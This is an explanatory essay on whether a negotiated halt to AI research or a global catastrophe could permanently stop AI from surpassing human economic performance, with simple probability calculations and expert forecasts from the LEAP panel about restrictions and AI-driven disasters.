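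Some features of AI make a halt easier to enforce now. The largest training runs use so much power that they are hard to hide, and advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company. But enforcement could get harder. If the amount of computing a dollar buys kept growing by 30% a year, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $53 million in twenty years, even without better algorithms. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict chips and research as well.

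### How long could an agreed halt last?

A halt to AI research would fail if even one capable country continued it. Suppose ten countries could develop advanced AI and agree to stop, and each has a 0.5% chance a year of breaking the agreement, independently of the others. Any one country would have a 61% chance of keeping the agreement for a century, but the chance that all ten would is only 0.7%. Inspections and sanctions could make violations rarer, though one country's violation could also prompt others to follow.

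To keep AI out for good, a halt would have to last much longer than a century. If a halt has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a hundred years and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand. It can have a real chance of lasting forever only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking fast enough. For example, if the risk starts at 1% and halves every fifty years, the halt has about a 48% chance of never failing. Someone who expects a permanent halt therefore has to explain why it would become steadily more secure, even as the banned technology became easier to build.

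Governments have shown in 2026 that they will restrict AI, but so far only narrowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts and superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

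On 12 June, just after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive limited who could use two finished models but didn't end the research, and by November Epoch AI was testing Fable 5.2. Such restrictions may even encourage other countries to develop their own models, and China already has the chips and expertise to run a supercomputer as large as LineShine.

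A serious accident could lead governments to restrict AI. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Some panelists expected such events to prompt protective rules before anything worse happened. Such rules could slow AI for years, but countries have kept building aircraft and chemical plants after far deadlier accidents.

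### Catastrophe

A catastrophe could also end AI research without anyone choosing to stop it. LEAP asked experts about events that kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is rapid until 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance of such an event from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI. If progress is slow, the median expert gives a 2% chance of one caused by AI.

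These figures are much too high to use as estimates of the chance that AI never surpasses human economic performance. Losing 10% of humanity would be horrifying, but it would leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-2010s, when AI research was already advancing quickly. To prevent AI permanently, a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everybody or destroy advanced industry beyond recovery, and it would have to happen before AI surpassed human economic performance. A catastrophe caused by AI that already did all work better and more cheaply than people would come too late.

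Many survey forecasts assume no major disruption to science, so they leave out the risk that something stops AI for good. A forecaster who uses them has to add that risk herself. If she thinks AI has a 95% chance of eventually surpassing people if research is uninterrupted, and a 5% chance of being permanently stopped before then, her overall probability that AI will surpass people is about 90%.
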